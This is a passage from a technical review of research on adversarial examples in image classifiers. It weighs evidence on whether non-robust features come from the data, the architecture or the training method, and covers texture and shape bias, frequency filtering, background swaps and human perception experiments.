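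The networks had therefore begun to share something before they learned anything useful for the test set. One likely reason is that each change to the first layer's weights is a weighted sum of the pictures in the batch, and photographs of all classes share properties such as overall brightness. This similarity would come from the data but not from a feature that predicts the label. BenShmuel's measure also ignores the sign, so an angle below 40 degrees doesn't guarantee that an attack on one network would harm the other. In longer runs, changing only the learning rate left accuracy about the same but greatly changed the final angle, so the similarity of two networks depends partly on how they are trained.

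Comparisons between architectures give mixed results. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found that attacks usually transferred within a family of models but rarely between vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and convolutional networks. Even within one convolutional family, attacks transferred between two models only 28% of the time in one direction and 24.9% in the other on ImageNet. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) tested attacks designed to transfer and found that they could do so between the two kinds of architecture. Low transfer can therefore be partly due to a poorly chosen attack.

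An architecture influences which patterns in the data a network learns, so low transfer between architectures does not prove that the shared patterns are artefacts of design. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a simple example, a task on which attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

Retraining is better evidence than transfer that a pattern is in the data. An artefact of architecture could make an attack work on every ResNet, but learning it would not help a new network recognise unaltered photographs. The ensemble score doesn't distinguish such artefacts from patterns in the data, so some of the attacks that Crawford and colleagues attribute to brittle features may exploit faults of the ResNet design. Repeating their measurement with an ensemble of different architectures would help separate the two.

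### Features that depend on the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They tested three such methods: contrastive learning, which gives similar internal codes to altered copies of the same picture; masked-image learning, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. After training each network on a constructed dataset, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its codes. They then divided the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy the same method achieved when trained on the original pictures.

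On CIFAR-10, the contrastive learner scored 0.433 on the non-robust dataset and 0.791 on the robust one. The lowest scores across supervised learning and the three other methods were 0.307 on the non-robust dataset and 0.791 on the robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, supervised learning scored 0.645 on the non-robust dataset, but contrastive learning scored 0.074. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not truly useful features.

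However, the comparison favours the robust dataset, because its images visibly resemble their labelled classes, while those in the non-robust dataset match their labels only through faint patterns. Training without labels gives a model little pressure to learn these patterns, so it will mostly learn to represent the visible objects. The comparison alone therefore can't establish that the patterns are useless.

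Li and colleagues avoided this problem in an additional experiment. They extracted brittle patterns from each of the three label-free methods and added them to images of random noise, so there was no visible object to learn instead. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Source of the brittle patterns | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
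|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

In each row, the patterns were most useful to the method they came from. A supervised learner got little from the contrastive patterns even though it had the labels. This is good evidence that brittle features depend on the training method. But the contrastive learner identified 60.02% of ordinary photographs after training only on noise with faint patterns, so those patterns must correspond to something in real images. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if every method can use it, which is stricter than Ilyas and colleagues' requirement that it correlate with the label.

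Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between three supervised convolutional architectures but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNets. This suggests that architecture isn't the main source of what networks share. The data can't be the whole source either, because all the networks trained on the same pictures, so the training task also matters. Part of the gap between training methods came from how Li and colleagues made the attacks. Attacks on the contrastive objective left classification accuracy at 70.31%, but a simplified version reduced it to 33.20%.

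### Brittle parts of visible patterns

A non-robust feature may also be a small part of a pattern that people can see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, distinguishes robust features, such as the whole shape of a dog, from two kinds of non-robust feature. Some non-robust features respond to a small part of the visible pattern, such as the texture of the dog's nose, and others respond to an unrelated statistical quirk of the dataset.

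To look for brittle features tied to visible patterns, researchers trained networks on attacked images with wrong labels, then tested them on images built to match a robust network's activations. A network that had learned only unrelated quirks should do no better than chance. With random labels, accuracy on these CIFAR-10 test images was 21–23%, depending on how robust the source network was. With a fixed permutation of the labels, which controls for leaked robust features, accuracy fell to 11–14%, just above the 10% expected by chance. On ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, it was 22–24%, about twice chance.

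The CIFAR-10 evidence is therefore weak, but the permuted labels make the test hard to pass. Visible shapes were paired with the wrong classes in training, so relying on them should have pushed accuracy below chance. The test images may also contain brittle features that the robust network used, and a network could recognise these features without detecting any part of a larger visible pattern. Crawford and colleagues found that networks learn brittle features from robust datasets, which fits either explanation.

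Springer and colleagues suggest that two networks may recognise the same visible pattern through different small parts of it. If so, attacks made on a slightly robust network should transfer better to other networks, because such attacks have to change more of the pattern. In tests with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 2, attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 rarely caused other architectures to predict the wrong class the attacker had chosen. Attacks made on a slightly robust ResNet-50 succeeded far more often.

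A network may rely on a real feature that other networks don't use, which blurs the line between a shared feature and a fault of one model. Suppose one network recognises cats by their whiskers and four others use their ears. An attack that adds faint whiskers to a dog could fool only the first network, so the ensemble score would class it as a private fault, even though whiskers are a real feature of cats. Interference between features in superposition could also look like a private fault or a shared weakness, depending on whether different networks store the features in similar arrangements. Retraining would show that the whiskers are useful, because a new network could learn them from the attacked images and then use them to recognise real cats. The 11.3% that Crawford and colleagues got with random labels suggests that such patterns played little part in the attacks designed not to transfer.

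## Experiments that remove or swap parts of an image

Researchers can measure how much an existing network relies on faint patterns in ordinary photographs by editing the photographs and leaving the network unchanged. They change one kind of content, such as fine detail, texture or background, keep the rest the same, and check whether the prediction changes.

Removing a feature can affect a classifier differently from swapping it, as the classifier with one visible and one faint coordinate shows. Its score is 0.1·x₁ + 100·x₂. A typical positive input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.01, so the faint coordinate contributes 1.0 of the total score of 1.1. Setting it to zero lowers the score to 0.1, and the answer is still right. Giving it the other class's value, −0.01, lowers the score to −0.9, and the answer is wrong. The removal test shows that the classifier can get the right answer without the faint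 coordinate, even though the swap test shows that this coordinate outweighs the visible one.

Researchers can also train a new network on edited images. This shows whether the remaining content is enough to predict the label, but not whether a network trained on whole images uses it.

### Filtering out fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves make up sharp edges and fine detail. A filter separates them:

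$$x_{\text{low}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_r\odot\mathcal F(x)\big),\qquad x_{\text{high}}=x-x_{\text{low}}.$$

Here 𝓕 is the Fourier transform, which computes the strength of each wave, and the mask M_r keeps only frequencies within a radius r. A low-pass filter keeps x_low, and a high-pass filter keeps x_high.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed that the high-frequency part of an image correlates with its visible content within a given dataset, so a network learns to use both. They illustrated this with eight test pictures. A network classified each one correctly from its high-frequency part alone but wrongly from its low-frequency part, even though the low-frequency part looks much like the original to people. Because these pictures were selected, they show that this can happen but don't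 establish how often.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy was above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and about 50% when only high frequencies remained. The high-frequency images were too faint to see until the researchers rescaled the pixel values. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer raised the same kind of result in a 2019 comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In reply, Engstrom and colleagues welcomed it as another example of networks learning from patterns that people can't interpret.

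The result shows that fine detail alone can predict the label, but not that a network trained on whole photographs depends on it, because these networks were trained only on fine detail. Fine detail can also be semantic. The outline of an ear, for example, contains high frequencies, and a high-pass filter keeps some of that outline.

Yin and colleagues tested networks trained on whole images by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test pictures and recording the error rate. Each wave had an L2 length of 4, more than twice the maximum possible under the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. It also reduced accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast, a mostly low-frequency change, from 85.66% to 55.29%.

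High-frequency patterns might be brittle because they are weak. Yin and colleagues found that natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, so an attacker who can change an image only by a fixed amount can overwrite the high-frequency part more easily. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, high-frequency patterns would be directions in which the data vary little.

But frequency doesn't fully determine what a network is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting it to be more accurate on foggy pictures. Its accuracy on the foggiest ones was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for the standard network. The noise matched the strength of each frequency in fog, but lacked fog's particular spatial arrangement.

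Later work has weakened the idea that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise. *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* calls this a common misconception and reports that these examples are not confined to high or low frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the frequencies in a network's gradient and found that they depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on vision transformers mainly through low and middle ones. Removing high frequencies is therefore only a rough way to remove non-robust features, because it leaves some of them in place and removes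 some detail that people would use.

### Photographs that only the robust network gets right

*Natural Jammers* uses filtering to argue that brittle patterns sometimes mislead networks on unattacked photographs. It uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to compare a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 1.

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
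| Standard network right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The paper uses the term "jammed set" for the 2,140 images that only the robust network classifies correctly. With other convolutional architectures and similar training budgets, this set makes up between 4% and 5% of the images. The proposed explanation is that a high-frequency pattern in each of these images points to the wrong class, and the robust network is less sensitive to it.

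To test this, the researchers removed all frequencies beyond a radius of 50 on a 224 × 224 grid. The standard network's accuracy on the jammed set rose from 0% to 31.8%. On images that both networks had classified correctly, it fell from 100% to 85.1%.

These starting points are 0% and 100% because the researchers sorted the images by whether the networks classified them correctly. On the jammed set, an edit can therefore only raise the standard network's accuracy or leave it at 0%. Suppose 64% of the jammed images are borderline cases, where the standard network is about equally likely to choose the right class or a wrong one. If an edit made the network choose again at random between those two classes, it would get about half of these images right. Its accuracy on the whole set would rise to about 32%, even if the images contained no misleading pattern to remove.

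Several of the paper's other results also fit this explanation. Accuracy on the jammed set rose when the researchers zoomed in, with all six resampling methods they tried, and also when they painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it. The paper presents this as a sign that the finding is robust, but we would also expect it if almost any edit helps. Cropping 2% of the picture moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set and 873 new ones in. The paper calls this a paradox, since individual failures are fragile while their total number barely changes. It is not a paradox if many of the images are borderline, because a small crop changes which of them the standard network gets wrong but not how many borderline images there are.

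*Natural Jammers* doesn't include a control experiment that could separate the explanations. Two standard networks trained from different random starts also disagree on some images. Researchers could collect the images that only the second network gets right, apply the same filter, and measure what share the first network then classifies correctly. If the share is again close to 32%, the recovery isn't specific evidence about robust networks or non-robust features. If it is much lower, the case for misleading high-frequency patterns becomes stronger.

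In another experiment, the researchers combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label 0.17% of the time, slightly above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. When they recombined a jammed image's own high and low frequencies, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time, so splitting and recombining the images did not cause the low rate.

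The paper concludes that the misleading patterns work only when they line up with the rest of their own picture. A simpler explanation is that the high frequencies contained little evidence for the wrong class. If a network confuses two similar breeds of dog, most of the evidence for either breed may come from the visible dog, and fine detail may only decide between the two. Moving that detail onto a picture of a teapot wouldn't make the network classify it as a dog. Either way, these patterns behave differently from the ones in the relabelling experiments, which a new network could learn from pictures of one class and use to recognise another.

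### Texture against shape

The best-known swap test uses cues that people can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape from one photograph with the texture of another, for example the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a technique in which a neural network repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. This gave 1,280 images in 16 categories. They scored each network by

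$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers naming the shape}}{\text{answers naming the shape or the texture}} .$$

ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%, while people chose the shape in 95.9% of such answers.

They also repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture isn't built into the architecture. A second network could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the right class 70.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary pictures, but only 10.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. Tiny patches are enough to classify many ordinary ImageNet pictures, although that doesn't mean a standard network relies only on them.

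Texture in this sense is different from the faint patterns that adversarial attacks exploit. People can see elephant skin, many would accept it as a reason to say "elephant", and a perturbation within a small budget can't replace it with cat fur. Texture bias therefore makes it more plausible that networks use local patterns, but it isn't direct evidence that they use non-robust features.

The network may also contain more information about shape than its answers show. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture of such images from a network's internal activations. Using AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers were 77.9% accurate for shape and 65.6% for texture. Using ResNet-50's activations just before the final pooling step, they were 66.2% accurate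 for shape and 80.9% for texture.

Other researchers argue that the images favour texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, and often distorts the shape. In its experiments, the preference for texture rose with the amount of texture in the background.

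The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of only the test's own categories. On average, the networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so about three-quarters of their answers were neither. When limited to the test's categories, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%. For the same networks and images, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the test's categories.

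### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 50 images from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mostly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

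| Network | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that modern training reduces this reliance. But by their own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy under shuffling even if it relied equally on both cues. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet, which they acknowledge could affect the results.

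Their choice of images also makes removal look less harmful. Most were the validation pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and these probably contain plenty of evidence of several kinds. As the two-coordinate classifier showed, a network can still classify correctly without a cue that would determine its answer if the cues disagreed. Their results are good evidence that standard networks don't need texture to classify clear pictures, but they don't refute Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks often classify by texture when it conflicts with shape.

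Kim and colleagues avoided mixing cues by showing networks images of pure shape or pure texture. They scored each network by where it ranked the correct class, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. A standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the images of Geirhos and colleagues. However, Kim and colleagues used different classes for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so the score partly depends on which classes a network recognizes easily.

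Whether robust networks appear to rely more on shape depends on the test. On the older cue-conflict images, 12 adversarially trained networks showed a clear shift towards shape. On the new images, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference and no improvement in how well the networks used either cue. A shape-bias score can rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture, even if it is no better at recognising shape.

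In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a neater design. They used a diffusion model to make sets of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same patches, a network can only reliably classify both correctly by using the arrangement. Guessing at random among the nine categories would get both right about 1% of the time.

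Adversarial training increased shape bias on the older test but had no effect on this score. Two vision transformers had similar ImageNet accuracy (76.35% and 74.96%), but the first got both pictures right for 23.61% of the pairs and the second for 77.78%. The second had learned from images paired with text. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, and adversarial training doesn't necessarily make it do so.

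### The same tests on vision-language models

Vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can test whether instructions change which cue the models use. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these models on the images from Geirhos and colleagues. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50 but below people. Rewording the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. The preference therefore depends partly on which of the available cues the model's answer is based on.

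In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the test to seven kinds of conflict. In one, they combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. Gemma 4 models favoured the high frequencies, while most other families favoured the low ones. People chose the low-frequency object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. In another conflict, they wrote the name of one object over a picture of a different one. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the pictured object 29.4% of the time, and the largest did so 96.5% of the time.

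Prompts had a limited effect on which frequencies the models relied on. For the two models the researchers studied further, the best prompts raised the choice of the low-frequency object to at most 67.5%. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs to the image-processing part of each model, leaving its original weights unchanged. With these inputs, the models chose the low-frequency object about 99% of the time, and other inputs made them choose the high-frequency object 87% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently use both low and high frequencies, so a preference in a conflict test doesn't measure what a model can recognise.

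*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that training with language makes small image classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape.

Other tests suggest that texture, colour and context still matter a great deal. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) reduced objects to white silhouettes on black, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 84.55% to 17.12%. But on a set of thin objects, 16 open-weight models averaged 47.5% on the original pictures and 46.5% on silhouettes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified about 27% of Pokémon characters either way. Silhouettes remove colour, background and every edge inside the outline as well as texture, so the large drops can't be attributed to texture alone. *BareBones* adds that shrinking the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels may have caused some of the errors.

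### Changing the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Kai Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs from a nine-class version of ImageNet and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random one. Comparing these two versions is more informative than comparing either with the original photograph, because both have the same unnatural edges around the object. A network that does worse with random backgrounds must be using something in the background that is correlated with the class.

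They found that networks use background information, and that a background alone is often enough to predict the class better than chance. When they searched for the most harmful background for each object, the network misclassified up to 87.5% of the objects it had classified correctly on their own. That figure is for the worst backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. These results concern spurious features, like the snow behind the mallard, and not the faint patterns that adversarial attacks exploit.

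In their foreground test, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues placed one photograph partly over another on a white canvas and checked which object the model's label matched. Across models, the label matched the front object between 51.5% and 56.5% of the time. Because the "background" was a second object and not a scene, the result doesn't show how much context influences recognition.

Generative models can now make such changes without leaving cut-and-paste edges. In *LANCE* (2023), Prabhu and colleagues used a language model to change one detail in a photograph's caption, such as the weather or the setting, and a diffusion model to edit the photograph to match. The edited photograph is called a counterfactual image because it shows what the original might have looked like if one thing had been different. If the classifier gives a different answer for the edited photograph, the changed detail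 is a possible cause.

However, the diffusion model may also change the object slightly. A classifier that uses faint patterns could react to invisible changes in them, and the researcher would wrongly blame the new background. Researchers can control for this by running the photograph through the editor without changing the caption. Selection can also be a problem. *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of generated pictures, keeps those that several existing networks get wrong, so low scores on it don't show how often such scenes cause errors in general.

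### When an edited image leaves the manifold

Errors on all these tests are hard to interpret because the images are unlike anything in the training data. A silhouette, a heavily filtered photograph or a cat with elephant skin probably lies off the data manifold. If a network gets one of them wrong, it may rely on the missing or altered cue in ordinary pictures. But it may also fail simply because training never determined what it should do with such an image.

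The repainted ImageNet pictures illustrate this. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures, while one trained on repainted pictures reached 79.0%. The pictures therefore contained enough information, but the first network couldn't use it. It may have failed because it relied on texture, because it had never been trained on such pictures, or both.

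Geirhos and colleagues recognised this problem with silhouettes and line drawings, and chose style transfer because it keeps the image statistics more natural. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a large share of answers named neither cue, which suggests that this only partly worked. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues also accept that their images are probably outside the training distribution, but report that the models usually named one of the objects in more than 90% of cases, so outright confusion is unlikely to explain their results. The models could still weigh the cues differently in such pictures than in ordinary ones.

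Training on the edited images brings them into the training distribution but, as in the filtering experiments, produces a different network. Researchers also sometimes have to use images off the manifold. When two cues always occur together, as in the two-coordinate example, ordinary images can't show which one a network uses, so a researcher has to separate them artificially.

Comparing two equally unnatural images makes it harder to attribute a difference in accuracy to unfamiliarity. For example, objects pasted onto matching and random backgrounds have the same cut edges, and the wolf and elephant anagrams have the same patches. For faint patterns, a similar test would compare removing a suspected feature with making a random change of the same size, on images chosen without looking at the network's answers. Photographs in which the cues are naturally separated, such as a mallard on snow,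 need no editing, but they usually differ from other photographs in more than one way.

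## Comparisons with human perception

Calling a pattern non-semantic makes a claim about people, but few researchers tested that claim on people in the early years of the field. It could mean that the pattern has no effect on people's judgements, or it could make the weaker claim that people wouldn't accept the pattern as a reason for the label.

### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. Each person saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the pictures, the researchers attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a first layer to each network to blur the picture roughly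 as the eye does. Each colour value could change by up to 32 out of 255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to notice.

Such a large perturbation might simply make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned it upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in the same 38 people's answers.

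In another condition, both of the answers offered were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane that the attack had altered so that models would classify it as "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbation influenced their choice as well as degrading the image.

These pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. In an untimed version of the cat-and-dog task with 50 people, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% for attacked pictures and 8.9% for control pictures. They suggest that a large perturbation may hide the parts of the animal that people need to identify it, which could also explain some of the original effect.

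### Smaller changes and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. They showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment with 389 people, one copy of an omelette photograph might be pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so a general preference for the cleaner copy can't explain the results.

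Averaged over all perturbation sizes, participants chose the copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At the smallest size, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If we assume that an observer either detects the pattern or guesses, people detected it on 4% of trials and the network on 71%. Two more experiments, with 389 and 396 people and different controls, also found a small bias in the direction the networks predicted.

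Unlike ordinary PGD attacks, these perturbations targeted six networks at once and were designed to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling. This favours patterns that many networks share, and perhaps patterns that people can interpret. When Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a cat picture towards "dog", it looked less like a dog if they attacked fewer networks, but they illustrated this with only one picture.

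People may also have been responding to faint traces of visible shapes. In another experiment, they preferred perturbations made with vision transformers to those made with convolutional networks. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, and people were slightly more likely to choose perturbations with more edges (a correlation of 0.16). The results therefore don't establish that people are sensitive to patterns with no semantic content.

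### Guessing what a machine answered

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In most of them, participants guessed the label a network had given to an adversarial image. Several experiments used abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently classifies as an object. In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random one for 48 abstract patterns, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they had all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants picked the network's label more often than expected by chance.

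Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that Zhou and Firestone's agreement figure counts participants instead of answers. Someone who guesses on all 48 patterns will match the network about once, and Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with it. About 45% of participants guessing at random would therefore count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% expected from guessing. Much of the agreement came from a few images, including one that looks like a chain-link fence.

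Dujmović and colleagues then showed 200 people ten of these patterns, with four possible labels each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, which is close to the 25% expected by chance. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People can evidently use colour and shape to narrow down the options, but they rarely see the object. They did no better than chance on coloured static that the researchers made to fool two networks.

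Most of these images were not made by altering a photograph, so they provide little evidence about how people perceive small changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda picture, but they suggest that the limit may be eyesight rather than understanding. However, Elsayed and colleagues note that people see no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even when it is magnified.

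### Perturbations made with robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared how attacks made with standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 affect people. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest changes to the pictures had an L2 norm of 30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the picture would shift each value by about 20 levels out of 255.

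Attacks on the standard network barely affected people's answers, but the largest attacks on a robust network changed about 90% of them. When an attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real picture of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

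The same photograph and perturbation budget can give a meaningless pattern or a recognisable animal, depending on which network the attacker uses. This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between semantic and non-semantic features. Neither the size of a change nor its influence on people is enough to separate them, since even changes of 2 out of 255 affect people slightly. The distinction is clearer if a semantic feature is defined as one that people would accept as a reason for the label. Under this definition, a pattern that slightly sways people's choice between two pictures of an omelette is non-semantic, because it gives them no reason to call either picture a cat.

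### Why robust networks have meaningful gradients

The gradient of a class score, shown as an image, usually looks like noise for a standard network but tends to highlight the object for a robust one. Repeatedly changing an image along a robust network's gradient can also produce a recognisable picture of the class. Researchers call gradients with these properties *perceptually aligned gradients*.

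Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain them by *off-manifold robustness*, which means that a network responds less to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. For a class score f, the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold is

$$\rho=\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2},$$

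where P_x keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the manifold at x. They prove that, for very small random noise, ρ is also the share of the network's response that the off-manifold part of the noise would cause by itself. A network that ignores off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient along the manifold.

In the two-coordinate example, where the data lie on the line x₂ = x₁/100, the fragile classifier has score 0.1·x₁ + 100·x₂ and a ρ of about 0.9999. Following its gradient changes almost only the faint coordinate, x₂. The robust classifier, with score 1.1·x₁, has a ρ of about 0.0001, and following its gradient changes the visible coordinate, x₁.

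The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so the more important claim is that robust training lowers ρ. This isn't obvious, because adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network has to stay sensitive along the manifold to tell the classes apart, while the penalty can remove its sensitivity elsewhere. In their experiments, off-manifold robustness correlated well with perceptual alignment. However, they measured alignment by comparing the network's gradients with those of a generative model, not by asking people.

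They also prove that the best possible classifier's gradients lie on what they call the signal manifold, which leaves out any part of the image independent of the label. But the signal need not be semantic, and if penguins always appear on snow, it includes the snow. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on thousands of faint features, so its gradient would look like noise.

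Off-manifold robustness may therefore be only part of the explanation. If robust networks also rely less on faint patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, their gradients will highlight the visible features they still use. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are less accurate on clean images, which suggests that they fail to use some predictive information.

### Images that only a network recognises

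Networks can also give the same answer to inputs that people would tell apart. In the two-coordinate example, the fragile classifier gives both (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.012) a score of 1.1, although their visible coordinates belong to opposite classes. The classifier is too sensitive to the faint coordinate and not sensitive enough to the visible one. The second fault is known as excessive invariance.

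In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the equivalent in image classifiers. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at some layer of a network. The researchers started with noise and adjusted it until the activations matched, much as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust dataset.

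In each experiment, 20 to 23 people sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and did little better than chance on those from the last layers. The networks still gave each metamer the same label as the original photograph. People also struggled to recognise late-layer metamers from networks trained without labels, and from networks trained on repainted pictures to reduce texture bias.

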